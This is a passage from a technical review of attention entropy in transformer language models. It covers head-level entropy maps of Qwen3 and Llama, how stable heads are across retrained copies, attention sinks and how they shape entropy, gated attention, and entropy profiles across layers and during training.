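Chen and colleagues mapped the heads of three open models, using versions not trained for chat. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 28 layers of 16 heads, and Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32. They used 100 examples from each of 11 benchmarks. The average length per benchmark ranged from 78 tokens for school mathematics problems to 3,760 for questions about long documents, so most of the texts were much longer than a Wikipedia sentence. Each cell of a map shows one head's normalised entropy at the last token of the text, averaged over all the benchmarks.

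In Qwen3-0.6B, four of the 448 heads had a normalised entropy above 0.5 on every benchmark: heads 1, 7 and 12 in the first layer and head 6 in the second. Three heads, in layers 4, 25 and 28, stayed below 0.06. The consistently broad heads are in the first two layers, as in GPT-2. Because the models, texts and entropy formulas all differ, this agreement is some evidence that the pattern is general.

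A head with a normalised entropy of 0.5 is still far from attending evenly. Its effective support is about 9 tokens out of 78, or 61 out of 3,760. Chen and colleagues inspected these heads on samples from three benchmarks and found that the broad heads concentrated half of their weight on selected tokens across the text that seemed relevant to the answer. In the three low-entropy heads, half of the weight stayed close to the last token. If the broad heads do select relevant tokens, "bag of vectors" is the wrong description for them. But a few heatmaps are weak evidence, and it is easy to see relevance in a set of tokens after learning which ones the head attends to.

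### Rigid and dynamic heads

Xu and colleagues sort heads by a much stricter limit. They cut a long text into segments and call a head rigid if its entropy is at most 0.00001 nats in every segment, and dynamic otherwise. An entropy this low requires a top logit about 14 higher than any other. Chen and colleagues' limit of 0.06 for low-entropy heads allows almost 0.5 nats on a text of 3,760 tokens, nearly 50,000 times as much.

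Rigid heads are therefore an extreme kind of focused head, but dynamic heads are not necessarily broad. A head with an entropy of 0.41 would count as dynamic. So would a head whose entropy stayed at exactly 4 nats for every query, because the rule depends only on a head's highest entropy. The name "dynamic" does fit the curves that Xu and colleagues plotted, in which the entropy of these heads rises and falls from query to query.

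Xu and colleagues base their finding that a head can change type between texts on a set of maps of Llama-3.1-8B. To make the maps, they replace the queries in each segment with two vectors, one holding the largest value of each entry and one the smallest. They do the same for the keys and apply softmax to the products. The maps use these results instead of the model's ordinary attention weights, which would be slow to compute for long texts.

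Extreme values tend to produce large logits, which push entropy towards zero. The paper's algorithm also leaves out the division by $\sqrt{d}$. Llama-3.1-8B has *d* = 128, so this omission alone makes the gaps between logits about 11 times as large, and a gap of 14 on this scale is only about 1.25 on the usual one. A head could therefore look rigid on these maps and still spread its attention over many tokens. The maps show that the approximate entropy changes with the text, which is enough for the paper's purpose of deciding how much computation to give each head, but they are weaker evidence about the heads' actual attention weights.

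This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that some heads are consistently broad or focused across 11 benchmarks. Chen and colleagues looked at one query token per text and averaged over many texts, which hides most of the variation. In Xu and colleagues' method, a single segment above the limit changes a head's type. Some heads may well have a stable average but still vary a lot from one query to the next.

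### Does the architecture fix the map?

Chen and colleagues found that the maps of the two Qwen3 models were very similar. Both models have the same number of layers and heads per layer, but their token vectors have 1,024 entries in Qwen3-0.6B and 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B. The map of Llama-3.2-1B, which has a different arrangement of layers and heads, looked different. Chen and colleagues conclude that the entropy pattern is closely related to the architecture and call attention entropy a stable architectural attribute.

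There is a problem with this conclusion if it concerns individual heads. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads:

$$\text{output} = \sum_{h} A^{(h)} X\, W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

Here *X* holds the token vectors, $A^{(h)}$ the attention weights of head *h*, $W_V^{(h)}$ its value matrix, and $W_O^{(h)}$ the part of the layer's final matrix that applies to it. Swapping two heads along with all their matrices leaves the sum unchanged. Before training, all heads in a layer get random weights from the same distribution, and nothing in training favours head 3 over head 12 for any role. The position of a head within its layer is arbitrary, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. In Qwen3, two neighbouring heads share each set of keys and values, so heads have to move in pairs, but the pairs are interchangeable and so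 are the two heads in a pair.

For two models trained independently, the entropies of same-numbered heads in the same layer should therefore be uncorrelated on average. Chance would produce some correlation in a single layer of 16 heads, but the average over 28 layers should stay within about 0.15 of zero. Chen and colleagues compare the maps by eye and don't report this correlation. If Qwen3-1.7B also had exactly three broad heads in its first layer, the odds that they would again be numbers 1, 7 and 12 by coincidence would be less than one in 400.

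The maps could also look alike simply because layers, unlike heads, are not interchangeable, since each layer works on the output of the one before. If the first layers of both models are broad and the next ones focused, the maps will have similar horizontal bands even if the heads within each band are in a different order. Clark and colleagues noticed that heads in the same layer of BERT tend to behave alike, which would strengthen such bands.

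Models with different numbers of layers and heads can also have similar attention patterns at similar relative depths. *Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) uses 20 Wikipedia passages to assign each head of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B to one of nine geometric patterns. When each model's depth was divided into ten equal parts, all three models had the same most common pattern in eight of them. However, one pattern was the most common everywhere beyond the first tenth, which makes agreement more likely.

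Retraining the same model with different random starting weights is a more direct test. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this with 26 small GPT-style designs, training 50 copies of most of them. For each head in one copy, they searched the same layer of another copy for the head with the most similar attention weights. In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Many middle-layer heads had no close counterpart in the other copies, even though the architecture and data were identical.

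A similarity of 0.70 is also lower than it sounds, because the measure is the cosine between two sets of attention weights, which are all positive or zero. On a prompt of ten tokens, a head that attends evenly to everything visible and a head that attends only to the previous token would score 0.54. However, two heads can attend to different tokens and have the same entropy, so entropies may be more stable than the attention patterns behind them. Weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small during training, made heads considerably more similar between copies.

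Trott found that even the layer can vary. He examined nine copies of each of four models from Pythia, a family made for research, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in every copy, after about 2 billion tokens, but their location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some copies and in layer 4 in others. Researchers who merge separately trained models face the same difficulty, so the method in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) matches each head in one model to its counterpart in the other before combining their weights.

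If the Qwen3 maps do match head by head, the most likely explanation is a common origin, which some model families have. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that were all derived from a single 24-billion-parameter model by repeated pruning and further training. The heads that remain after pruning could easily keep their order. Shared random starting weights might also have a lasting effect, since *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports a detectable fingerprint of the starting weights after training on about 10 billion tokens. But the two Qwen3 models have matrices of different sizes, so they can't have started from identical weights.

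*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) does not mention shared starting weights in its account of pre-training. The models were trained on the same data, about 36 trillion tokens, in the same three stages. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned from the outputs of larger ones, but the report describes this as part of the later training for chat and reasoning, and Chen and colleagues used versions that had not gone through that training. Shared data and methods could make the two models develop similar kinds of heads in similar layers, but would not put those heads in the same order.

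Comparing the models' weights would help. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested several similarity measures on pairs of open models, though not on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. On a measure that compares attention weights, models that share a pretrained parent scored at least 0.997, and unrelated models scored below 0.01. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B scored 0.084, which is far too low for one to be a lightly modified copy of the other but ten times the highest score for an unrelated pair. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 0.013.

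Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which also both have 36 layers of 32 heads, would make a good second test of whether heads with the same layer and head number have similar entropies. Qwen3-14B has a different layout. The Pythia copies could serve as a control, because they share an architecture but start from different random weights.

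## Weight on first tokens and separators

Many heads in trained transformers give most of their weight to a separator or to the first token of the text, almost regardless of what the text says. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" for such tokens. Concentrating weight this way gives a head low entropy, but its effect on the model also depends on the value vectors of the tokens it attends to. If a head gives 97% of its weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is close to zero too, even though its entropy can be as low as that of a head that picks out the verb in every sentence.

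### Separators in BERT

Over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT goes to the separator tokens. If attention were even, the two separators in a 128-token segment would together get about 1.6%. Some heads in the early layers give disproportionate weight to the classification token, and some in the deepest layers do the same for full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training run.

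Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to a separator is a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing. This would explain why most words that are not nouns attend to the separator in head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs. Another possible explanation is that each separator gathers information about its passage for other tokens to read, but separators would then have to attend broadly over the passage, and they give more than 90% of their weight to themselves and each other.

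To test the idea, Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of BERT's loss on hidden words with respect to each attention weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Attention to separators becomes high at layer 5, and from that layer on, the gradients for it are very small.

The formula for a head's output shows what this test measures. Because $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, the gradient of the loss *L* is

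$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the separator's attention weight is small when the separator's value vector is short or points in a direction that doesn't matter for the prediction. This gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but softmax weights must sum to one, so one weight can't change alone. Moving a little weight from the separator to word *k* changes the loss in proportion to $\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot (v_k - v_{\text{sep}})$, which can be large even if the separator's term is zero. A small gradient is therefore good evidence that separators contribute little to the output, but it doesn't show that the same weight could go to other words without increasing the loss.

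### The first token in GPT-style models

In GPT-2, the first token gets 57% of all attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. Vig and Belinkov call this "null attention". They left it out of their analysis as uninformative, because other tokens seemed to attend to the first one by default when they found nothing relevant elsewhere. They set a 90% limit for query tokens to keep a small remainder of attention from having a disproportionate influence after rescaling.

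Skipping query tokens that give the first token more than 90% of their attention can make a head's entropy unrepresentative. In a head that gives the first token 97% on average, at most 30% of query tokens remain, since each of these gives at least 10% to other tokens and the average across all query tokens is only 3%. The head's entropy then describes only this minority.

Newer and larger models also have strong sinks. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token received 46.7% of attention on average in a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one of its layers. *Contribution Weights* reports shares of 63% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

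Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that on average put more than 80% of their weight on the first token. In the Llama 3.1 family, these make up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. The last figure implies that at least 63% of the largest model's attention goes to the first token. The paper's introduction puts that share at almost 80%, but this is the share of heads.

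The lowest layers put less weight on the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models* measured attention from the last token of 4,096-token texts and found that the first token often got more than half of it, except in the bottom two layers. The initial layers of GPT-2 also give the first token little weight. These layers have the broadest heads, so part of the contrast between broad early heads and focused later ones may come from the attention sink.

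### Splitting entropy into two parts

The effect of a sink on entropy can be calculated exactly. Let *s* be the weight on the sink, and let $p_j = \alpha_j/(1-s)$ be the weights on the other tokens after rescaling them to sum to one. Then

$$H = -s\ln s - \sum_j (1-s)\,p_j\,\big[\ln(1-s) + \ln p_j\big]$$

$$H = \big[-s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)\big] + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

The term in square brackets is the entropy of the split between the sink and all other tokens, which is at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The other term is the entropy among the remaining tokens, $H_{\text{rest}}$, multiplied by their share of the weight.

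Suppose a head gives 57% of its weight to the first of 128 tokens, the sink, and spreads the rest evenly. The split between the sink and the other tokens contributes 0.68 nats of entropy, and the even spread over the other 127 contributes 0.43 × ln 127 = 2.08, for a total of 2.77 nats. Removing the sink and rescaling the remaining weights raises the entropy to ln 127 = 4.84 nats. The effective support, which is the exponential of the entropy, rises from 16 tokens to 127.

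As the sink's share grows, the pattern among the other tokens has less and less effect on the total:

| Weight on the sink | Entropy if one other token has the rest (nats) | Entropy if the rest is even over 127 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.84 |
| 0.57 | 0.68 | 2.77 |
| 0.71 | 0.60 | 2.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

When the sink receives 97% of the attention, the pattern among the other tokens can change the entropy by at most 0.15 nats. BERT divides the sink weight *s* between two separators, which adds a term of at most *s* ln 2.

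Including the first token in the entropy calculation can change which of two models appears to have more diffuse attention. *Contribution Weights* reports average entropies of 1.40 nats for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 1.21 for the 8-billion-parameter one with the first token included, and 2.42 and 2.61 without it. The larger model spreads its remaining attention more widely, but it also gives more attention to the first token, which brings its overall entropy below the smaller model's.

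Switching from Shannon to Rényi entropy doesn't distinguish sink heads from retrieval heads. *Page-EntroKV* (2026), which uses entropy to decide which tokens a model can drop from memory, shows that a head with nearly all its weight on a sink has low Rényi entropy of every order, as does a head that retrieves one relevant token. It therefore removes the first four positions and rescales the remaining weights before computing entropy. But rescaling hides how little weight was left, so a head with only 0.1% of its weight outside the sink would have maximum entropy if that 0.1% were spread evenly. Reporting *s* and $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately avoids both problems, and they still determine the total entropy.

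Excluding only fixed positions also misses sinks that occur later in the text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation can act as a local sink, and suggests looking for tokens with high attention weight and short value vectors. Local sinks might explain why Chen and colleagues say the low-entropy heads in Qwen3-0.6B mostly show sink behaviour, even though those heads put much of their weight on tokens near the end of the text.

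### Why models form sinks

Softmax weights have to sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that this leads to sinks on a task where the head has to act only at a trigger token. A softmax model that does well on the task must have a strong sink at all other positions, and the trained model put nearly all its weight on the first token at those positions. ReLU attention, which doesn't require the weights to sum to one, solved the task about as well with almost no weight on the first token. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026), two-layer models that had to learn word pairs from their input also formed more sink heads when the weights had to be positive and sum to one.

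The training task also affects how much attention the first token gets. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about one million parameters to find a value planted in random-looking text. When the models also had to predict every next token, the first token got 31.6% of the attention. When they were trained only on the final answer, it got 4.9%, and they found the value about equally often. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. But the ReLU result suggests that a sink requires both weights that must sum to one and many positions where a head has nothing useful to read. The size of the sink also varied widely across three runs that differed only in their random seed, with the first token getting 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention.

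The first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the logits are still high.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Each layer mixes averages over other tokens into each token's vector, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Attention to a token with a short value vector barely changes the other tokens' vectors. The researchers changed one word in the input to Gemma 7B ("greatest" to "best") and tracked how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much more when they removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text, and the heads' attention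 also became smoother.

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became more common in longer contexts, as the mixing argument predicts. When a model was trained with the marker always in first position, removing it afterwards raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This is weaker evidence for the mixing argument, because the model had not been trained on text without the marker and might have failed for other reasons. Models trained without a fixed marker formed sinks on whatever token came first.

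### Removing the sink by design

If sinks exist because heads need a way to do nothing, then another way to do nothing should make them unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues tested a gate that multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. The average first-token share fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in the layer with 83% it fell to 4%. The model also predicted text slightly better. Their other gates show which features matter:

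| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, depends on the current token | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| Applied to the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only when the gate can shut off a particular head at a particular token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise found that gates based on the current representation eliminate sinks, while gates based only on position or on the word itself do not. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their tiny models, where the share fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. Their gates averaged 0.686, so they had hardly learned to close.

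By the formula above, if the proportions among the other tokens stay the same, entropy rises as the sink's share falls, until the share reaches $1/(1+e^{H_{\text{rest}}})$. This value is 1/2 if one other token has all the remaining weight, and 1/128 if the remaining weight is spread evenly over 127 tokens. But a model trained with gates can also learn different proportions. In Rizwan and colleagues' models, average entropy at 96 tokens was 1.63 nats without the gate and 1.40 with it, though this difference may also be noise. In the last layer of Qiu and colleagues' model, the gate strengthened an existing tendency to attend to single tokens.

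In a model with gated attention, a head can spread its attention over hundreds of tokens and still contribute nothing, because the gate discards the head's output. Entropy alone is therefore not enough to find inactive heads, and researchers have to look at the gate values.

Another design adds a learned number *b* for each head to the softmax, as in gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released in 2025. With $z_{ij}$ for the logits, the weights become

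$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{z_{il}}}$$

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that gpt-oss discards the share of attention that goes to *b* and does not rescale the rest, so the weights on the tokens sum to less than one. Entropy can then be calculated in at least three ways. If *b* gets 57% of the attention and the rest is spread evenly over 128 tokens, the usual sum over the tokens gives 2.45 nats, including *b* as an extra token gives 2.77, and rescaling the token weights to sum to one gives 4.85.

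The learned number does not fully replace the first token as a sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the learned number absorbed much of the weight in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. MiniMax left the number out of the final design. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE* says the first token can still get substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a term similar to the learned number.

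*Affine-Scaled Attention* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the entropy of ordinary softmax, a learned sink term, and a new method in models with 3 billion parameters. The new method multiplies the softmax weights by a factor that depends on the current token and adds the same small amount to every weight. It had the highest entropy in most layers and put less weight on the first token. However, adding a positive amount to every weight flattens attention by itself, so the higher entropy may not come from the weaker sink.

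### Evidence that sinks have an effect

*Contribution Weights* challenges the view that sinks are passive. It measures how much each token adds to a layer's output in the direction of that output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention but accounts for only 14% of the contribution. That by itself fits the no-op reading, but the first token's value vectors also point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about +0.2 with each other. The paper argues that the sink cancels the drift that many small weights on irrelevant tokens build up.

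To test whether the first token's value vectors affect the model's output, the paper shrank them towards zero in layers 2 to 30. The model's predictions got steadily worse, so the vectors do have an effect. But the test changes more than 900 heads at once. A single sink head may still do very little, since small, nearly constant contributions from that many heads could add up to something the model relies on.

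The paper also points out that a head's output is smallest when the sink has somewhat less than all of the weight. Its formula for the length of the output is

$$\lVert o \rVert \approx \sqrt{s^2 \lVert v_1 \rVert^2 + 2s(1-s)\gamma + (1-s)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $v_1$ is the sink's value vector, $\kappa$ is the typical length of the weighted average of the other value vectors, and $\gamma$ is the dot product of that average with $v_1$. If the sink's vector is a fifth as long as the average of the others and their cosine is −0.2, the minimum is at *s* = 0.93. The output there is 0.185 times as long as the average of the others, compared with 0.2 when the sink has all the weight. With these numbers, cancellation makes little difference, and the head is nearly silent either way.

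Models that process images provide evidence for the passive view. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that sinks among the image patches held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output. When the researchers removed these sinks, much of the weight moved to the sink in the text, and the object the question was about gained no attention.

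*BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that the sink plays a more active role, encoding global information that shapes the model's output. This is possible for sinks that come late in the input. In a GPT-style model, though, the first token can't attend to anything after it, so its vectors can't contain information about the rest of the text. At most, the first token can add a fixed vector to each head's output, scaled by the weight that head gives it.

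On balance, the evidence supports the no-op reading, in which a head takes little from the sink, but the model still needs the sink itself. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction: a model may need its first token even if it can do without some of the heads that attend to it.

A head that usually attends to a sink can also have a specific function. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-text marker. The head's entropy is low in both cases, but it makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise, because the apostrophe has the longest value vector in their example and the marker has the shortest.

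## How entropy changes from layer to layer and during training

Averaging the entropy of all the heads in each layer gives a layer profile, which shows where attention is broad and where it is focused. Most published profiles are high in one of the first two layers and much lower a few layers later, but otherwise they differ a good deal. The differences between layers develop during training, since nearly every head starts out attending almost evenly and most then become more focused.

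### Layer profiles from BERT to Qwen3

Chen and colleagues computed layer profiles for Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on the same 11 benchmarks as their maps of individual heads. They divide each profile into three phases. Entropy falls sharply in the shallow layers, rises gradually and then declines in the middle layers, and rises again in the deep layers before a final fall. The shape was similar on every benchmark, whether the texts were short or long. Chen and colleagues call this progression universal and take it as further evidence that entropy depends on the architecture.

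Other groups have measured some of the same models in different ways. Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, studied four chat models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters as they answered TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite plausible but false answers. For each new token, they computed the attention entropy of every head and averaged it within each layer. Nishat and colleagues plotted entropy profiles for models they had fine-tuned on coloured-grid puzzles. Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Opening the Black Box*, fine-tuned BERT-base on ListOps, a task of evaluating nested operations such as finding the largest number in a list, and plotted entropy for three example sequences.

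| Study | Model | Inputs | Entropy | Shape across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens | Raw, all tokens | Broadest heads in the lower layers, most of all the first |
| Vig and Belinkov | GPT-2 small | Wikipedia sentences | Raw, without the first token | Many broad heads in the first two layers |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B | 11 benchmarks | Normalised, last token | Sharp fall, then rise and decline, then late rise and final fall |
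| Adeseye and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers | TruthfulQA | Raw, generated tokens | Highest in layer 1 (2.79), lowest in layer 3 (1.02) |
| Adeseye and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 28 layers | TruthfulQA | Raw, generated tokens | Highest in layer 2 (3.15), lowest in layer 25 (0.84) |
| Adeseye and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B, 26 layers | TruthfulQA | Raw, generated tokens | Highest in layer 9 (3.05), lowest in layer 18 (1.31) |
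| Adeseye and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 28 layers | TruthfulQA | Raw, generated tokens | Highest in layer 8 (2.45), lowest in layer 1 (1.20) |
| Nishat and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | Two grid puzzles | Raw, tokens of the grid to be solved | Starts at 4 to 4.4, lower in the final layers |
| Nishat and colleagues | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, fine-tuned | Two grid puzzles | Raw, tokens of the grid to be solved | Starts at 5.5 to 6, falls quickly to 2 to 3, falls again around layer 20 |
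| Ballout and colleagues | BERT-base, fine-tuned | Three ListOps sequences | Averaged over heads | Lowest mostly in layers 6 to 11, broad last layer |

The figures for the grid puzzles are in nats. Those for TruthfulQA are too if, as is usual, the logarithm is natural.

### How far the three phases hold

Two of these studies measured Llama-3.2-1B, so their results can be compared to check the three phases. Adeseye and colleagues used the chat version of the model, different texts and raw entropy, and they list the five broadest and the five most focused of its 16 layers. Entropy falls from 2.79 nats in layer 1 to 1.02 in layer 3, climbs to 2.74 in layer 8 and drops to 1.17 in layer 14. Layer 15 is on neither list, so its entropy must be in the gap between them, from 1.38 to 2.32. Layer 16 is at 1.38. Entropy rises and falls in the same order that Chen and colleagues describe.

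This match is good evidence that the shape is stable within one model, even after training for chat, but weaker evidence about transformers in general. The three phases contain five rises and falls, and the description doesn't specify where each begins or ends, so quite different curves could fit it. One model in the table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, doesn't match the description. This is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. Its first layer has the lowest entropy of all 28, so entropy can't fall from there, and the first phase is missing.

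The puzzle study also gives reason to doubt that the architecture fixes the profile. In its encoder-decoder model, entropy stayed between about 4.6 and 6.3 nats through much of the decoder after fine-tuning on small grids. After fine-tuning on large grids, it dropped steeply from the middle layers onwards and ended near 1 nat. Only the grids differed, not the architecture or the pretrained weights. In Qwen3-1.7B, however, the two kinds of training left nearly identical profiles. All these curves come from two puzzles, which the researchers picked because the models solved them after one kind of training and failed them after the other, and the researchers rule out general conclusions. Still, the encoder-decoder result shows that a profile can depend on training data.

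The most common pattern is broad attention in the early layers, which appears in BERT, GPT-2, both Qwen3 models, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen model with many experts (separate sub-networks, of which each token uses only a few). The last layer varies more across models. Its attention is broad in the fine-tuned BERT, but entropy falls again at the end in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2.

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of attention, makes the opposite claim, that early layers tend to have lower entropy and later layers higher. It supports this only with the phrase "empirical studies show" and gives no study, model or number. Its chapter on multi-head attention repeats that late layers are often more diffuse, again without a source. The DeepSeek model fits the first half of the claim and BERT's last layer fits the second, but most of the direct measurements show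 the opposite.

The survey also describes attention in early layers as local, and it may be easy to slide from "local" to "focused". It models a local head with weights that fall off with distance like a normal curve of width *w*:

$$\alpha_{ij} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{|i-j|^2}{2w^2}\right)$$

Away from the ends of the text, the entropy of such a head is about 1.42 + ln *w* nats. A width *w* of one token gives an effective support of about 4 tokens, and a width of ten gives about 41. Heads in early layers could therefore attend locally and still have higher entropy than heads in later layers that pick out one distant word.

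### Sinks, length and the query token

Attention sinks are weak in the lowest layers of many models, and their growth in later layers could produce part of the early fall in entropy. Suppose every layer spreads its attention over the non-sink tokens in the same way, with an entropy of 4 nats. A layer that gives the sink 5% of its attention then has a total entropy of 4.0 nats, and a layer that gives it 70% has 1.8. Entropy falls by more than half with no change in how heads attend to the rest of the text. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Adeseye and colleagues removed the first token, so growing sinks may account for much of the drop after layer 1 in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2. Sinks can't fully explain why early layers attend broadly in general, because Vig and Belinkov found broad early layers in GPT-2 after removing the first token.

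The low entropy in the middle layers of the fine-tuned BERT raises the same problem. Ballout and colleagues link this low entropy to the task. In layer 6, numbers attend to the operator that applies to them, and in layer 10, many tokens attend to the answers of the nested operations. But even before fine-tuning, BERT gives over half of its attention in layers 6 to 10 to separators. Ballout and colleagues removed these special tokens from their attention maps, but they don't mention removing them when they computed entropy.

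They tested one practical consequence by training single layers on a simplified version of the task. Training only layer 10 gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for only layer 12. They chose layer 10 because its attention maps were the easiest to read. Because they tried only these two layers, the result doesn't show that low entropy identifies the best layer to train.

Text length mostly affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek's answers to TruthfulQA averaged 26 tokens and Qwen's averaged 431. For prompts and answers of average length, the maximum possible entropy, averaged over an answer, is about 3.4 nats for DeepSeek and 5.3 for Qwen. Their mean entropies are almost the same, at 1.90 and 1.97 nats, but this is 57% of the maximum for DeepSeek and 37% for Qwen. After this rough correction for length, DeepSeek's attention is about as broad as Gemma's, which reaches 55% of its maximum,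 although Adeseye and colleagues describe DeepSeek's as concentrated and Gemma's as diffuse.

Dividing entropy by its maximum possible value also removes most of its rise within answers. In all four models, entropy was 0.28 to 0.72 nats higher in the last fifth of the answer than in the first fifth, and Adeseye and colleagues conclude that attention becomes more diffuse as a model writes. In Qwen, entropy rose from 1.53 to 2.25 nats, but the maximum also rose, from about 4.1 to 6.0 nats, so entropy stayed at about 37% of the maximum. By the same estimate, this percentage rose slightly in Llama and fell slightly in Gemma and DeepSeek.

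Sequence length has little effect on how a model's layers rank by entropy, because all layers process the same tokens. It therefore can't explain why DeepSeek's first layer has the most focused attention.

The choice of query token can affect the shape of the entropy profile across layers. Three studies measured Qwen3-1.7B at different query tokens. At the last token of a prompt, entropy rises and falls several times, following the three phases. For generated tokens, attention is broadest in the second layer and most focused in the 25th. Averaged over all the tokens of a puzzle grid, entropy starts at 4 to 4.4 nats and becomes clearly lower only in the final layers. The studies also used different texts, and Nishat and colleagues had fine-tuned the model, so the query token may not be the main cause of these differences. In all three studies, attention is broad near the start of the model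 and narrower near the end.

### What a layer average hides

If four heads in a 16-head layer attend evenly to all 128 visible tokens and the other 12 each attend to a single token, the layer's average entropy is 4 × 4.85 / 16 = 1.21 nats, which corresponds to an effective support of 3.4 tokens. Converting each head's entropy to an effective support before averaging gives 33 tokens. Neither figure describes any head in the layer, since each head attends to either 1 token or 128.

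Some layers mix heads with broad and sharp attention, including the first layers of GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B. Only three of the 16 heads in Qwen3-0.6B's first layer are consistently broad, so an early layer's high average entropy may come from a minority of its heads.

Adeseye and colleagues also report a dispersion index for the heads in each layer, and they mostly interpret a high value as a sign that the heads behave unevenly. In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest value among the ten layers they list is 1.10, in layer 1, which also has the highest average entropy. If their interpretation is right, the average describes the heads in layer 1 less well than it does in the other listed layers.

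Averaging entropy over a layer's heads can also hide changes. If one head becomes broader while another becomes more focused by the same amount, the average stays the same. Plotting one point per head, as Clark and colleagues did for BERT, avoids this problem and requires no extra entropy calculations, because the average already uses every head's entropy.

### How entropy falls during training

A transformer starts training with small random weights, so the logits are close to zero and attention is nearly even. How far entropy then falls depends on how much the logits come to vary. For a single query token with logits $z_j$, entropy can be written as

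$$H = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_j \alpha_j z_j$$

If the logits follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then over many tokens the first term is about ln *n* + σ²/2. The second term, the attention-weighted average of the logits, is about σ², because attention favours tokens with high logits. The difference is

$$H \approx \ln n - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

When attention scores over n = 4,096 tokens have a standard deviation σ of 1, entropy is 94% of its maximum, and it falls to 76% when σ is 2. The approximation behind these figures becomes inaccurate as σ approaches $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, about 4.1 here, where a handful of tokens hold most of the attention weight.

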